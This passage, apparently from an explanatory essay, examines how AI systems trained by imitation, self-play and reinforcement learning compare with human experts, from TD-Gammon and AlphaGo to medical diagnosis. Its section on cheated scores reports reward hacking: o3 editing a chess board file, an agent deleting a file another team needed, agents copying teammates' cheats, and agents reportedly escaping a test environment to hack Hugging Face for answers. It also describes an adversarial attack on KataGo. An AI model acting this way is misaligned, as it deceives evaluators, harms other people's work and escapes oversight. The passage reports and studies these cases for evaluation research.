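Here $Y_t$ is the network's estimate at step $t$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ shows how to change the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and, one move later, 60%. The later estimate is probably more accurate because it is closer to the end of the game, so the formula raises the earlier one towards it. $\lambda$ controls how much of the correction reaches positions further back. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the position just before the one rated 50% gets 70% of the correction, and the one before that gets 49%.

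At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate in the formula, which uses no expert opinion. Over many games, information about who won spreads back from the final positions to the opening.

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro tested both kinds of network against Gammontool, a program about as strong as a typical commercial one. Human beginners beat it about 40% of the time, intermediate players 60% and experts 75%.

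| Learned from | Hand-made features | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Expert moves | No | 59.4% |
| Self-play | No | 66.2% |
| Expert moves (Neurogammon) | Yes | 65% |
| Self-play | Yes | 73% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the networks were identical. The self-play network also won their direct match, by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games. Against Neurogammon, which had the features, self-play from the raw board won only 50% of its games. Once Tesauro gave a self-play network the same features, it won nearly 60% against Neurogammon. In these tests the features and the switch to self-play each added roughly 6 to 8 percentage points, so human knowledge of the game still helped about as much as the new training method.

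Self-play also had far more data. The expert database held just over 15,000 positions, while the largest self-play network without features trained on 200,000 games, or about 10 million positions, so it is hard to know how much of its lead would remain with equal data. But a program can keep producing games by playing itself, while no expert could label 10 million positions.

Tesauro noticed another possible reason for the difference. The expert-trained networks copied the experts' patient blocking style, which often led to complicated positions that the networks could not evaluate. The self-play networks tended to race, and they learned to handle the positions that racing produced. Behavioural cloning had a problem similar to that of the expert-trained networks, because the cursor drifted to places where no teacher had moved it.

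With the features and, later, a short search, TD-Gammon came close to the best human players. Version 1.0 lost a net 13 points in 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost 1 point in 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. A game can be worth several points because players can double the stakes. The loss per game fell from about 0.25 points to 0.025. But these are small samples of a dice game, and one more win could have reversed the last result, so they support only the claim that TD-Gammon played about as well as the masters.

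On some decisions, however, the program was better than the masters. For 30 years, nearly all experts had answered certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost checkers. When the program played out the position after each move thousands of times with different dice, splitting did better. This evidence was not fully independent, because the same program had chosen the split and played the test games. But some top players then tried splitting in tournaments and did well with it, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

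A vote among the experts could not have found this improvement, because nearly all of them made the same mistake.

### From imitation to winning at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, usually with about 250 legal moves to choose from. DeepMind's program AlphaGo began by imitating people. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the human player's next move. It was right on 57.0% of held-out test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network.

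They then made a copy and trained it further on the results of games against earlier versions of itself. The two training rules are almost the same:

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a\mid s)}{\partial \sigma}\qquad\qquad \Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\; z_t$$

The first rule changes the weights $\sigma$ to make the human's move $a$ more likely. In the second rule, $a_t$ is a move the network chose, and $z_t$ is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. This rule makes every move the network played in a game more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. It is crude because most lost games contain good moves, but over many games, good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses.

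When neither network used search, the one trained on game results beat the one trained only on human moves in more than 80% of their games. This is a very clean comparison because the two networks had the same structure and the first started as a copy of the second.

The full AlphaGo program also searched through possible continuations, using a network to decide which moves to examine. The weaker, human-trained network worked better for this. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The stronger network was more useful for judging who was ahead in a position. The researchers had it play 30 million games against itself and trained another network to predict the winner from one position in each game. The complete program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

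In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. They started it from random play and gave it the rules, a way to score finished games and the fact that the board is symmetrical. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

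The researchers also trained an identical network on the KGS games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training and 51.3% for a larger AlphaGo Zero network after 40 days. But AlphaGo Zero was playing better than the human-trained player within 24 hours, so ranking the two by agreement with professionals would have put the weaker player first.

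Agreement with experts is not useless as a measure. Silver and colleagues had found that among human-trained networks, small gains in prediction brought large gains in playing strength. But a policy that plays better than professionals has to disagree with them sometimes, so at some point further agreement stops being an improvement. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted the winners of professional games better than the human-trained network did, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207, although it had never seen a human game. (The paper's text has this the other way round, but these are the figures in its data. The human-trained network also put very little weight on predicting winners.)

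### How search becomes the teacher

AlphaGo Zero's training looks a lot like behavioural cloning, except that the teacher is the program's own search. The network looks at a position and returns a probability $p_a$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. The program then examines the position more carefully with 1,600 simulations. In each one, it follows a path of moves into the future, choosing at every step the move with the highest value of

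$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average estimate of the positions that simulations have reached through that move, $P$ is the probability the network assigns to the move before any search, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. Early on, the search mostly follows $P$. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and $Q$ matters more. When a path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move that led there.

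At the end, the program converts the number of visits to each move into a probability $q_a$. Suppose the network first gave move A 50% and move B 10%, but the search found that A loses a group of stones five moves later. The 1,600 visits might then include 300 for A and 1,100 for B, which gives 19% and 69%. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a q_a\log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is the loss from behavioural cloning, with the search's choices in place of a person's. The network learns to see at a glance what the search had to calculate. The next search starts from these better first impressions and looks further along better lines, so its choices improve too, and the network can learn from them in turn. The first term corrects $v$ with the real winner $z$. Without it, the network and the search could agree with each other and both be wrong.

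AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play also depends on search after training. The final program, which combined the network with search, was rated 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the program that beat Fan Hui.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and it used the same algorithm and type of network as Zero. Starting from human games may have made Master weaker, but Master also used hand-made features and an additional method of evaluating positions, so the match doesn't show which difference was responsible.

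Human beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training. It also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and then came to prefer previously unknown variations.

### Why StarCraft needed human games

Learning from scratch worked much less well in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Each step offers about $10^{26}$ possible actions, and a game has thousands of steps. AlphaStar, another DeepMind system, used human games throughout its training (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

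In their example of the difficulty, a policy has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training on results discourages building them. Training would favor aircraft only if the policy built and controlled them well over thousands of steps, which it is very unlikely to do by chance.

AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games. Reinforcement learning then penalized it for moving too far from the policy learned from those games, and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game. The demonstrations kept promising strategies in use long enough to test whether they worked.

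Ordinary self-play, in which a policy trains only against its latest version, had another weakness. The policy could go round in circles and forget how to beat older versions, because strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. To prevent this, Vinyals and colleagues created a league of almost 900 players. The main agents trained against a mixture of current and past players, with more games against those they found hardest to beat. Other agents trained only to find the main agents' weaknesses.

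The researchers entered AlphaStar anonymously on the game's official online ladder. After imitation alone, its average rating was 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked human players. After 44 days of league training, its ratings with the three races a player can choose were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar played under speed limits that a professional player had approved, so the gain did not come simply from clicking faster than people can.

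This is a large improvement over imitation, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best human players. Its opponents didn't know whom they were facing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that their test doesn't measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly to look for weaknesses. Strong Go programs have since lost to unusual play aimed at their weaknesses.

### What makes improvement possible

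Outcome rewards train a policy on how well its actions work, whereas imitation trains it on how often the teachers chose them. In the earlier braking example, a cloned policy braked well only 5% of the time. Suppose further training rewards only good braking, and each round triples the odds of it. The policy then brakes well 59% of the time after three rounds and 93% after five. It can also learn an action that no teacher tried, if it tries the action itself.

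Self-play keeps game results informative because the policy plays a copy of itself, which is always about as good as the policy, however strong both become. No human teacher can be an equal opponent once the policy is better than all of them. If a policy wins a share $p$ of its games, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the standard deviation of the result is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 against an equal opponent, but only about 0.1 against a fixed opponent that the policy beats 99% of the time. At 100%, every game has the same result, so the policy can learn nothing from it.

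The benefit of outcome rewards and self-play depends on having a score that reflects what people want and on being able to run many inexpensive trials. The largest of Tesauro's networks without hand-designed features took two weeks to train on a workstation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that the main Go run of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, used the equivalent of about 41 years on one of Google's TPU chips, spread over 5,000 of them. A replication by Facebook used the equivalent of about 74 years on one graphics processor. Despite all this computing, the games themselves cost nothing and hurt nobody. Tesauro pointed out that this advantage can disappear outside games. A financial trading program, for example, has only a fixed amount of market history and can't replay the market to see what would have happened.

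The policy also needs some early success. Two-player games provide this automatically, because when two random players meet, one of them wins. Tesauro explained that dice also help by bringing a backgammon program into varied positions, whereas a program for a game without dice might explore only a narrow set of positions and develop a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. He suggested that such games would need another source of randomness. AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves partly at random and added noise to the network's initial move probabilities.

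Most tasks have no such guarantee of success. A robot that moves at random will almost never assemble anything, and a weak language model may never solve a hard problem. Even mediocre demonstrations are valuable in these cases, because they raise the chance of success from almost zero to a level that training can improve.

### Do checkable answers teach a language model anything new?

Some language model tasks also have a clear outcome. A program can compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys training that uses such checks, so nobody has to read each answer. People still write most of the problems and supply the correct answers or tests.

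A widely used method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem $G$ times. Attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight, compared with 57% for a model that solves it once in ten. As before, learning depends on early success, which here comes from the earlier training on human writing.

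Because the method builds on attempts that already succeed, researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument relies on a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

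$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that before training, a model solves half of the problems in a test 40% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first half 90% of the time and the second half never:

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% | 59% | over 99% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better when only one answer is wanted, but the untrained model solves more problems when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this kind of crossover in the models they tested. They concluded that the training mostly concentrated abilities the models already had.

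Other researchers disputed this in the same year. *ProRL* (2025) reports that after longer training on more varied tasks, a model solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it got. Another objection is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. If the answer is a small whole number, a model with 256 attempts may hit it despite faulty reasoning, so a high pass@k can exaggerate the untrained model's reasoning ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that the trained models do better on that measure.

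The results are compatible if short training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce, while longer training on suitable problems also adds new ones. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a model that gives every possible text some tiny probability would solve every problem with enough attempts. A "new" ability is therefore usually one that previously appeared too rarely to be useful. Random play could also have produced AlphaGo Zero's best sequences of moves, but it would have taken far too long.

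AlphaGo showed a similar trade-off in 2016. Reinforcement learning made its network better at choosing a single move but worse at supplying varied moves for the search. Losing variety matters when a reliable checker can pick out the right answer from 256 attempts, but it matters little to a person who asks a model one question and gets one answer.

Concentration can still be enough to surpass the teachers, as it was for the chess models that transcended their data.

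In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe a counterpart to self-play in which one model proposes problems and another tries to solve them, so the problems can get harder as the solver improves. The rules of Go guarantee that every game is valid and has a winner, but a proposed problem may be impossible or pointless, or it may come with a wrong answer that the solver then learns. Yang and colleagues warn that the proposer, the solver and the judge can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stalls or declines.

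### Robots that practise after watching

Learning from outcomes is harder for robots than for board-game programs, because real trials are slow and can break things, and success may be hard to detect automatically. Much of a robot's early learning therefore comes from demonstrations. *RL-100* (2025) describes a system that first imitates people operating the robot remotely, then improves through reinforcement learning, first on recorded attempts and then on the real robot. It succeeded in all 900 test trials across seven tasks, including folding cloth and pouring, and worked about as fast as the human operators or faster.

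This is good evidence that practice can remove the failures that remain after imitation. But as in the cube-lifting experiment, the comparison is only with people who had to do the task by controlling the robot.

### When the score can be cheated

A Go program can only place stones, so it can raise its score only by winning. An AI agent working on a computer may have other ways to raise its score. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win a chess game against the engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and it never won fairly. Someone who saw only the results could have concluded that it played chess better than any human.

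*Reward hacking* means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task as intended. D-REX's loophole in Q\*bert was a mild example. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it strengthens whatever earns the reward. Suppose 1% of attempts at a hard programming task pass by cheating and the rest fail. In a group that contains a cheating attempt, GRPO gives only that attempt a positive $\hat A_i$. If each round of training triples the odds of cheating, the cheating rate rises from 1% to 71% in five rounds, and the training score rises by the same amount.

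Recent models vary greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

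These figures cover more than tampering with a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A check of the disk would have shown success, even though the other team had lost a file it was using. Similarly, a policy can wrongly appear to Pareto-dominate its teachers if the comparison omits a cost feature on which it does worse.

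Cheating can reverse a comparison with people. Suppose human programmers pass 60% of a set of tasks and an agent passes 70%, but the agent cheated in 15% of its runs. If all of those runs passed, it solved only 55% of the tasks honestly. A lead of 10 percentage points may therefore mean little until someone has checked the agent's passing runs for cheating.

The cheating rate also depends on the circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. A low cheating rate for one agent working alone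 is therefore weak evidence about how the same model behaves in a team.

Cheating is difficult to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to check each agent's reasoning and actions for steps that break the rules or go outside the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in a set of computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

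Designers can make cheating harder by denying the policy access to the score and by checking its work with tests not used in training. Even a hidden answer key needs protection. According to InternetUA, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

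## How is superiority shown on a task whose outcome can be scored?

Even a score that no policy can cheat means little without a human score to compare it with, and researchers often collect the human score carelessly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI models in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons, although developers often describe their models as superhuman.

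*HumanVQA* (2026) found similar gaps in 101 reports on tests for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution. Without these details, a reader can't tell how long people had to answer or whether they could see the small details they were asked about.

### What makes a comparison with people fair?

A comparison with people is more informative when readers know exactly who those people were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. These details matter because the same system can beat one group of doctors and only match another, as in the prostate study.

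The time limit can also decide who scores higher. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved a lot since then, but a comparison at only one time limit can still be misleading.

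A person who earns a flat fee for each answer has a reason to hurry that a policy doesn't have. Paying people for good results makes it more likely that their scores reflect what they can do.

Test conditions can differ between the person and the model and still be fair. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read. A person who had to play chess from a written list of moves, as the small chess models did, would have a similar handicap, so a fair test would let the person see a board.

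The test cases should be new to the policy and to the people who designed it. If engineers train ten policies and report the one with the highest test score, some of its lead is luck, and they need another set of cases to find out how much. Picking the best result from several measures creates the same problem. If researchers compare a policy with equally good people on ten independent measures, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" advantage ($1-0.95^{10}$). They can avoid this by choosing the main measure, the number of cases and the statistical test before they see any results.

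### How many games or cases does it take?

Take a policy that would win 55% of its games against some group of players in the long run. The researchers accept a 5% chance of calling an equal policy better, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the real advantage. The number of games they need is

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.842\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2\approx 616$$

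or about 620. A normally distributed result exceeds its mean by 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, and by 0.842 standard errors 20% of the time. The advantage is squared in the denominator, so a smaller one is much more expensive to detect. A true win rate of 60% takes about 150 games, and one of 52% takes about 3,900. TD-Gammon's 40 games against Robertie would have had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if the program's true win rate was about 69%.

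Researchers need fewer cases if they test the policy and the people on the same ones. For example, suppose a policy and a doctor read the same 400 scans with known diagnoses. Both are right on 300 and both are wrong on 40, while the policy alone is right on 38 and the doctor alone on 22. The policy scores 84.5% and the doctor 80.5%. If these scores came from two separate sets of 400 scans, chance would produce a lead this large about 7% of the time. Because the scans were the same, only the 60 disagreements matter, and chance would produce the policy's 38 to 22 lead on those about 2% of the time.

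The arithmetic is different for a policy that has never failed. Suppose it dominates all $n$ demonstrations that the researchers held back. If its true failure rate were $p$, the probability of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy fails on none of $n$ demonstrations, its failure rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. With 100 demonstrations, it could still fail on 3% of new ones, and showing that it is γ-superhuman at γ = 0.99 takes about 300. If it fails once, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the same claim requires over 470 demonstrations.

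The sample size in these formulas is the number of independent cases. Recordings of the same person resemble one another, so a thousand recordings from 20 people amount to fewer than a thousand independent cases. If each person made $m$ recordings and the correlation between two recordings by the same person is $r$, the effective number is the total divided by $1+(m-1)r$. With 50 recordings each and a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand recordings are equivalent to about 170 independent ones. Recording the same people for longer hardly helps, so recruiting more people is usually better.

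### How can researchers remove luck from the result?

In poker, a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one for a long time. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) tested Pluribus, a program that had learned by self-play, at a table with five human professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. To give the professionals a reason to play seriously, the researchers divided $50,000 among them according to how well they did.

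Even 10,000 hands of poker can be too few to show that one player is better than another. If the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), the average over 10,000 hands has a standard error of 0.1 big blinds, which is more than a good professional might expect to win per hand.

The researchers therefore used AIVAT, a method that Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) describe in *AIVAT*. It estimates how much of each result was luck and subtracts it:

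$$\hat u = u-\sum_t\Big(V(h_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[V(h_t)\mid h_{t-1}\big]\Big)$$

Here $u$ is what the program won in the hand, $h_t$ is the state of play after a random event, and $V$ is an estimate of what that state is worth to the program. The sum covers every deal of the cards and the program's own choices, because a good poker program often chooses among several actions at random, with known probabilities. Suppose the program receives two aces, which $V$ values at 5 big blinds, while the average starting hand is worth nothing. If it wins 8 big blinds, its AIVAT score is +3. If it receives bad cards worth −0.5 and loses only 0.2, its AIVAT score is +0.3.

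An inaccurate estimate $V$ doesn't bias the result towards either side. Each correction is the difference between a value and its own average, so the corrections average zero in the long run, whatever $V$ is. A poor $V$ removes less of the luck. In a match between people and a poker program, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation by 85%, so they needed 44 times fewer hands to reach the same conclusion. The method requires knowing the program's exact probabilities, and the humans' choices still add noise because their probabilities are unknown.

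After the correction, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. An equally skilled player would do at least this well by chance about 3% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that Pluribus was better. The size of its lead is very uncertain, with a 95% lower bound of only about 0.007 big blinds per hand. The result applies to the professionals as a group, and the test was too small to show that Pluribus was better than the best of them.

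### Can the teachers' own records show that a policy is better?

Testing a new policy can be dangerous or expensive, for instance when it chooses treatments for patients. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well it would do from records of what other people or policies did. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recordings that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

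$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

$R_i$ is the total reward in recording $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy, and $\beta$ is the teachers' policy. If the new policy is three times as likely as the teachers to take a recorded action, that recording counts three times as much.

For a small example, take 1,000 recorded decisions, each with two possible actions and a success worth 1:

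| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Times the teachers chose it | 900 | 100 |
| Successes | 450 | 80 |
| Probability under the new policy | 10% | 90% |
| Weight of each recording | 1/9 | 9 |

The teachers succeeded 53% of the time. The estimate for the new policy, which nobody has run, is $(450\times\tfrac19+80\times 9)/1000=0.77$. Its standard error is about 0.08, so a rough 95% lower bound is 0.64, well above the teachers' rate.

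Now suppose the teachers had chosen B only 10 times, with 8 successes. Each of those recordings has a weight of 90. The estimate is still 0.77, but one more or one fewer success would change it by 0.09. The standard error is about 0.25, and the lower bound falls to 0.35, below the teachers' success rate of about 50%. The new policy is as good as before, but 10 recordings of B are too few to show that it is better than the teachers. If the teachers had never chosen B, the records would contain no information about B.

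The rough bound also assumes that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when a few recordings carry most of the weight. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a bound that doesn't need it. They first cap each weighted reward at some value $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. When every recording has the same cap, their bound is

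$$\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the capped rewards, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. In the first version of the example, with $c=9$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 0.48. That is below 0.53, so by this stricter standard the 1,000 decisions don't prove that the policy is better than its teachers. Ten thousand decisions with the same proportions would raise the bound to 0.70.

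Longer tasks are much harder, because the weights multiply. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the teachers to take each action in a 20-step recording, that recording gets a weight of more than 3,300. Most others get a weight near zero, so the estimate depends on a handful of recordings. This is a problem for policies that surpass their teachers, since they often do so by choosing actions the teachers rarely chose.

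When the teachers are human, nobody knows the probabilities in $\beta$, so researchers have to estimate them from the same recordings, for instance by behavioural cloning. People also act on things that the records leave out. If doctors give treatment B mainly to patients who look strong, and nobody writes down who looked strong, B will seem better than it is. The bound doesn't account for errors in the estimated probabilities or for the missing information. Records can therefore justify starting a careful trial, but they can rarely replace it.

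### What does a rating mean when strength runs in circles?

In games, researchers usually summarise strength with a rating. The Elo system, the best-known one, predicts that a player with rating $R_A$ will score

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

against a player with rating $R_B$. With one number per player, a rating can only describe strength that is nearly *transitive*, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

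Suppose instead that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. If they all play each other equally often, they get equal ratings, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every game. The ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Add seven copies of B, and A's average score rises to 66% while C's drops to 34%. A now has the highest rating and C the lowest, although C still beats A 70% of the time.

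This matters most when opponents can choose how to play. The forum thread *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* gives the example of a system that wins 95% of its games. If the other 5% are scattered accidents, they matter little, but an opponent who can steer the game towards situations where the system fails can win much more than 5% of the time. One contributor suggests reporting the highest-ranked person the system beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. The cut-offs are arbitrary, as the contributor says, but a large gap between the two people would reveal a weakness that a single rating hides.

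### How did weak players beat a superhuman Go program?

A real Go program turned out to resemble Burden's imaginary Deep Blue, which could beat a champion and lose to an amateur. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

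Human amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. It wins against KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small group. The adversary then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. The three players therefore form a cycle, in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. The attack worked against other strong Go programs too, including ones the adversary had never played.

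The obvious remedy is to train the program on the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this and other defences. One version of KataGo had trained on hand-made positions of this kind, another had gone through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a third program used a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but new adversaries trained against each defended program won more than three quarters of their games. Most of these adversaries won with variations on the same ring.

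The trick barely lowers KataGo's average result when few opponents use it. If KataGo beats ordinary opponents 99% of the time, beats users of the trick 3% of the time, and meets one such user in every hundred games, it still wins 98% overall. If every opponent uses the trick, it wins 3%. The claim that KataGo is better than any human at Go therefore holds against people who play normally, but not against people who have studied the trick. Someone who wants advice on a normal game can rely on KataGo, but someone who has bet money on it beating every opponent cannot.

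KataGo is more vulnerable than people to this particular attack, because a decent human player can see the ring closing, and a person who lost to it once would watch for it in the next game. But the comparison may be unfair to KataGo as a test of general robustness. No champion has ever faced an opponent that practised over a huge number of games against a frozen copy of the champion's mind, and such an opponent might find a weakness. A fairer test of the worst case would let both sides study each other and adapt during a long match.

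In many tasks, such as reading scans for tumours, no opponent is looking for the model's weak points, so average performance is a more natural standard.

### Did Microsoft's system really beat doctors?

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that the MAI-DxO system had correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The results appeared in *Science* the same day. Chance is not a serious explanation for gaps this large, so the strength of the claim depends mainly on the conditions under which the system and the physicians were compared.

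The 304 hard cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them to teach doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the procedure. The doctor or the AI receives two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers and invents plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and found none that gave the diagnosis away.

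This is closer to medical practice than most earlier tests of medical AI. Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters that AI models already get perfect scores on multiple-choice questions, and that no patient had ever come to him "with a nice summary" (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

The physicians in the 2025 version were 21 generalists from the US and the UK, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, with a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* makes a similar objection to a study that compared an AI model with specialists in internal medicine on a task that emergency physicians do every day. For the same reason, Microsoft's 47% on emergency cases is a good baseline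 only if the physicians behind it regularly see such patients.

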